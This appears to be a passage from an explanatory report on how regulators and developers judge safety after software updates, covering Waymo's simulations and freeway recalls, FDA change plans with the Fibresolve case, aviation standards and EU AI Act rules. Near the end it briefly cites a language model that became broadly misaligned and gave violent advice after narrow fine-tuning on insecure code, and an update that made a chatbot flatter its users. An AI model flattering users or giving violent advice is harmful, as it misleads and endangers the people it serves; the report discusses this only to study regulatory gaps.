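A developer can reconstruct recorded road events in a simulator and test a new software version on them. Waymo did this with fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A developer can rerun such a collection on every candidate version before release, but like any regression suite, it covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

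The simulator has to predict events that never happened. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the drivers behind it will behave differently, and the recording doesn't contain their reactions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that the simulated result depends on the model and may not be definitive. Even judging the old version can require such guesswork. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, we can't tell from that outcome whether braking was necessary.

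### Releasing an update in stages

Another approach is to give the update to a few cars first and expand as they accumulate miles without incident. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale operation can settle how safe a car is, but large-scale operation is hard to justify while its safety is uncertain. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that some form of this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable. Their method limits the risk at each stage according to the evidence gathered so far.

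The early stages of a rollout can reveal only gross faults. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and 1% of its cars get the update, those cars drive 40,000 miles in the first week. Even if they have no injury crashes, the upper bound on their injury crash rate is 75 per million miles, about 20 times Waymo's human benchmark. The first week mainly helps by limiting how many people a bad update can harm. Its results also apply to the whole fleet only if the first cars meet the same conditions as the rest, and a dry week in Phoenix provides little evidence about floods in Texas.

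### Bayesian methods for a changed system

A Bayesian method combines test results with what engineers believed beforehand. This can greatly reduce the miles needed, but the answer depends on those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) used a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers specify only a few limited beliefs, and the method gives the least favourable conclusion from all the complete sets of beliefs compatible with them.

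In their example, engineers are 90% confident before road testing that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They want 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In terms of odds, they start at 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1. In the least favourable case, if the car isn't extremely safe, its death rate is only just above the human one, which makes the fault as hard as possible to detect. A clean run of n miles then multiplies the odds by about

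exp(1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n),

which reaches 19/9 at about 69 million miles. This is a quarter of the RAND figure. With only 10% confidence at the start, the engineers would need 476 million miles, far more than RAND's 275 million.

Zhao and colleagues then considered a version B that replaces version A after A has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

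B needs more miles than A did, even though the engineers have A's record and think B is probably no worse. This is because they started out 90% confident in A itself, but their confidence in B comes only from comparing it with A. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles on A increase the number B needs, because in the least favourable case they suggest that A was exceptionally safe and that B is one of the updates that made things worse.

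The crucial number is thus the engineers' confidence that the update did no harm, which can't be derived from A's mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a car's safety could come partly from simple subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. If an update leaves those untouched, some of the old argument still holds. For a retrained network, 99% confidence is a bold claim, because the networks in earlier cases often got better on average and worse at something that mattered. "No worse" here refers only to the overall death rate, so it allows negative flips if enough other cases improve.

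Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) later applied the idea, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, to a car whose software stays the same while its surroundings change. They object that current practice often either reuses old evidence in full or discards it. They considered a car moving from winter to summer driving, given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence added less and less. They left software updates to future work, so this ratio can't be used to estimate what an old version's miles are worth.

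Fitting a trend to successive versions is less reliable. Butler and Finelli examined one program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for their ten-hour flight after 23 corrections. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. Extending the trend also means assuming that every correction helps, but an update to a neural network may not.

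### Closed freeways

Waymo's freeway problems show that a strong average record can coexist with repeated failures in an uncommon situation. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026. In each, a car failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into a planned construction zone.

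In May, Waymo suspended freeway service in four areas to improve its software, according to SFist (2026). It had also just halted service in four southern cities because of extreme weather, two weeks after a recall over cars driving into floods. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo's construction-zone recall, its sixth, followed 13 incidents and covered about 4,000 cars.

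Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow. But on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide.

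Five of the six April events happened on a single day. The rule of three requires failures to be independent, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same unusual scene. The useful number of trials is also much smaller than the number of miles. If a car met a closed ramp once every 100,000 miles, even 271 million freeway miles would include only about 2,700 encounters, and Waymo's freeway mileage is still limited.

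The problem returned after a pause to fix it, which suggests that the changes did not cover enough cases. The changes may instead have worked for ramp signs while the November incidents had another cause, or a later update may have undone some of the improvement. It isn't clear from the public accounts which explanation is right.

These incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. The 82% figure covers injury crashes on surface streets, so driving into a closed work zone affects it only if someone is hurt in a collision. Waymo would have needed 841 more injury crashes over the same miles to match the human rate. The incidents also don't give a failure rate for freeways, which would require the number of freeway miles and a count of how often human drivers make the same mistake. The good record on city streets can't show that the cars are safe on freeways.

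KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. The corrected software will be a new version with no driverless miles on California's freeways. Waymo can't easily collect any, because MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers driverless testing as well as the taxi service. The case for lifting the restriction will probably have to rely on simulation, drives with a human at the wheel and whatever evidence the regulator accepts from earlier versions.

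## Rules for changing an approved model: medical devices, aircraft and the EU AI Act

California's regulator has to judge one company's corrected software, but regulators of medical devices and aircraft, and the European Union in its AI Act, need general rules for when a changed model counts as a new product and needs a new assessment. Requiring an assessment for every new set of weights would give manufacturers a strong reason never to improve a model, while an approval would mean little after the first update if no change required one.

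### Change plans for medical devices

In the US, the manufacturer of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law of December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, later changes that follow the plan need no further application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

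- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer fixes before it has a new model to test.
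- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts. A plan works rather like the contract for the taxiing system. The FDA approves the tests in advance, and the device keeps its authorisation if the retrained model passes them, however many of the model's weights have changed.

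If a manufacturer's new model fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can keep selling the old version or make a new application. It can't simply relax the tests. Releasing the new model anyway would deviate from the plan, which would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it.

A plan can cover retraining on new data, support for another make of scanner, or better performance for a subgroup of the device's existing patients. It can't change the device's intended use. The FDA also expects to reject most changes to the medical conditions or patients a device is for, because it would be hard to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective. The agency will consider plans for models that update themselves in use, and suggests limiting what those updates can change.

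Another rule guards against gradual drift. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer of the new device must show equivalence to the version that the FDA reviewed, not a version later modified under the plan.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, from the company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It gives doctors one of two results, "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". In November 2025, the FDA cleared a plan that allows three kinds of change to the algorithm: a different model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan (FDA, 2025). No new version may perform worse than the old one by more than a set margin.

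Imvaria has since used the plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe a second version that adds another network to the original. The new network also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the device uses the original network alone.

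The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| | Version 1 right | Version 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| 83 patients with IPF | 34 | 37 |
| 217 patients with other lung diseases | 188 | 191 |
| All 300 patients | 222 | 228 |

The two versions disagreed on ten patients. As there are only two possible results, exactly one version was right each time. The number of correct answers rose by six, so eight answers became right and two became wrong. Those two new errors give a negative flip rate of 0.7%, although with so few cases the true rate could be above 2%. The improvement is small enough to be due to chance, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call it modest.

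Under the plan, the new version could pass without being an improvement, as long as the confidence interval for the difference stayed above −10 percentage points. For patients with IPF, the interval ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the second version passed easily. But a ten-point margin is wide for a device that finds only 41% of these patients. A version that found 33% would miss about a fifth of the cases that the first version catches, and it could still pass in a large enough study.

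Losses from successive updates could also add up. The FDA's summary of the plan describes a comparison with "the prior version". For the second version, that was the original, but a fourth version might have to match only the third. The total loss is limited because every version must also meet the original targets of detecting more than 30% of IPF cases and correctly clearing more than 80% of other patients. Under those targets, the detection rate could still fall from 41% to just over 30%.

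The 300 patients are also a weak point, because they are the same ones Imvaria used to get the first version authorised, and their scans date from 2005 to 2018. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA warned that results might not apply to modern scanners, disagreed with the study's main measures of success and called the uncertainty about the device's benefits high. It authorised the device on condition that Imvaria collect newer data. The FDA's doubts apply equally to the second version, and comparing the two versions on the same patients can't reduce them. Such a comparison is still an efficient way to detect a difference between versions, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue, and no patient in this set was used for training.

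### How often manufacturers use change plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers had not yet been identified. These figures don't show how many manufacturers have changed a device under a plan, or whether patients benefited.

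Most manufacturers therefore leave their models unchanged. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on the regulation of medical AI, describes devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. Locking a model avoids regressions from updates, but its performance can still decline as hospitals change their equipment or treat different patients. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database can't capture this gradual decline because the decline doesn't count as a reportable event.

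Other countries may soon adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt them.

### Why aircraft software depends on traceable code

Aviation regulators traditionally judge software by how engineers developed it. Under standards such as DO-178C, engineers derive detailed software requirements from what the aircraft needs, then write code to meet them. They must trace each piece of code to a requirement and show that tests cover it. Code without a requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody asked for. When engineers change a few lines, they can use the same links to find which requirements the change could affect and which tests to repeat.

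This is modular reasoning with written records, and it fails for learned weights. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them. Engineers can trace the code that runs the network, but that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers and stays the same whatever the weights are, so tracing it reveals almost nothing about what the network will do. Tests that execute every line of code are equally uninformative, because a single input may run nearly all of it.

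*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE to the US aviation regulator, describes the same gap. People design conventional software so that others can understand and audit it, but a machine produces the detailed design of a trained model, and engineers can't trace that design directly to the aircraft's requirements. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu can fill part of the gap, but only for small networks with exact specifications.

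### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Developers have to show that their data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, that they controlled the training process, and that the trained model works on data it has not seen. They then have to show that the model still works after they have converted it to run on the aircraft's hardware. Deciding what evidence should count is difficult, and EASA oversaw a two-year research project by Airbus Protect and two partners to identify concrete ways of complying.

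SAE and EUROCAE are turning similar ideas into a joint standard, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It applies to machine-learning constituents, each made up of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers first set requirements for the whole system, then apply the new standard to the constituent and existing standards to everything else. Because a constituent can contain several models, engineers can assess models that depend on one another together, which should help with problems such as correction cascades.

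The first issue of the standard will not allow a model to learn after deployment, and it covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. Aviation standards grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft excludes levels A and B, the most critical. SAE and EUROCAE describe these limits as a cautious, incremental way to reduce the risk from an unfamiliar technology. They plan to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

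Their presentation describes no shortcut for requalifying a retrained model. It treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A model with new weights is different software, so the old model's qualification presumably doesn't carry over. The developers would have to repeat the checks on the trained model and on the version that runs on the aircraft, and also the checks on the data if the data had changed. They could keep the system requirements and the evidence about parts that the network doesn't affect. This is an inference from the structure of the draft, and the final text could be more specific.

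That text is late. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The responsible working group's page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

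### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Article 43(4) requires a new assessment whenever someone makes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that meets two conditions:

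- the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start are therefore exempt, much as they are under an FDA plan. The exemption explicitly covers systems that keep learning after release, which the aviation draft forbids. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider that describes its future changes too loosely could find out only later that the exemption doesn't apply.

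These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's separate device law, under which an update can require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a fixed model. The reform would add change plans to that law too. But such plans help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and the paper notes that manufacturers of innovative devices often can't foresee them.

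### A third of the original training compute

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under these rules, it is hard to decide who is responsible for a model after another company has fine-tuned it. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that base this decision on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

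The insecure-code experiment shows how little this threshold has to do with behaviour. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. When the model stays the same size, the weights cancel:

share of original compute = fine-tuning tokens / original training tokens.

OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4o, but suppose that the original training used 10 trillion tokens and that each of the 6,000 examples of insecure code had 500. Fine-tuning then used 3 million tokens, or 0.00003% of the original compute. Reaching the threshold would take about a million times as much, or more than six billion examples of that length. Even if these assumptions are wrong by a factor of a thousand, the experiment is still far below the threshold. Someone could therefore make a model broadly misaligned with far too little fine-tuning for the Commission to regard it as a new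 model.

The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high, so that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Its *General FAQ* explains that the Act has to balance innovation and regulation, and that not every modification should create a new model with a new provider. A small firm that adapts a chatbot to answer questions about its products could hardly take on the same duties as the company that trained the model.

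The threshold is also practical, because a company can estimate its compute before training starts but can't reliably predict how its training examples will affect the model's behaviour. The best forecasting method that Chen and colleagues tested was wrong about 30% of the time.

Crossing the threshold might not have exposed the problem. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a modifier's duties are limited to the modification. For most general-purpose models, those duties concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. Only providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them for serious dangers.

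The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick notes that any further training by that company is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would therefore not count as a new model, however much its behaviour changed. The developer would still be responsible for the model throughout its life cycle.

### Comparing the measures of change

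The four sets of rules differ in what they count as a significant change:

| Rules | Main measure | What can change without a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Intended use and performance | Planned changes that pass the agreed tests |
| Aviation draft | Development process | No exemption for retraining in the published outline |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance and intended purpose | Planned changes, and others that affect neither |
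| AI Act, modified general-purpose models | Compute | Modifications that use up to a third of the original compute |

Measuring compliance seems closest to what matters, since it concerns the effects of a change instead of its size. But a provider may not know what those effects are. A company that fine-tuned a high-risk system on a narrow dataset might believe that nothing else had changed, and it would have to retest the system widely to find out whether the law required a new assessment. The aviation draft avoids this problem because engineers can see at once whether the weights are different, but it makes even a harmless update expensive. Under the FDA's approach, which lies between the two, the manufacturer has to test every planned update but doesn't have to wait for the agency.

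A strict trigger also helps only if the tests that follow it can detect the problem. If GPT-4o had been a regulated coding tool, tests of how well it wrote the requested code would not have revealed its violent advice, whichever rule had prompted them. Fibresolve is easier to regulate because it has only two possible results. Its second version can misclassify patients, but a large enough study would show how often. A fixed set of performance tests can cover most of what such a device does. It would leave much more untested in a general-purpose chatbot, because the manufacturer would have to choose the tests without knowing which of the chatbot's many other behaviours an update might affect.
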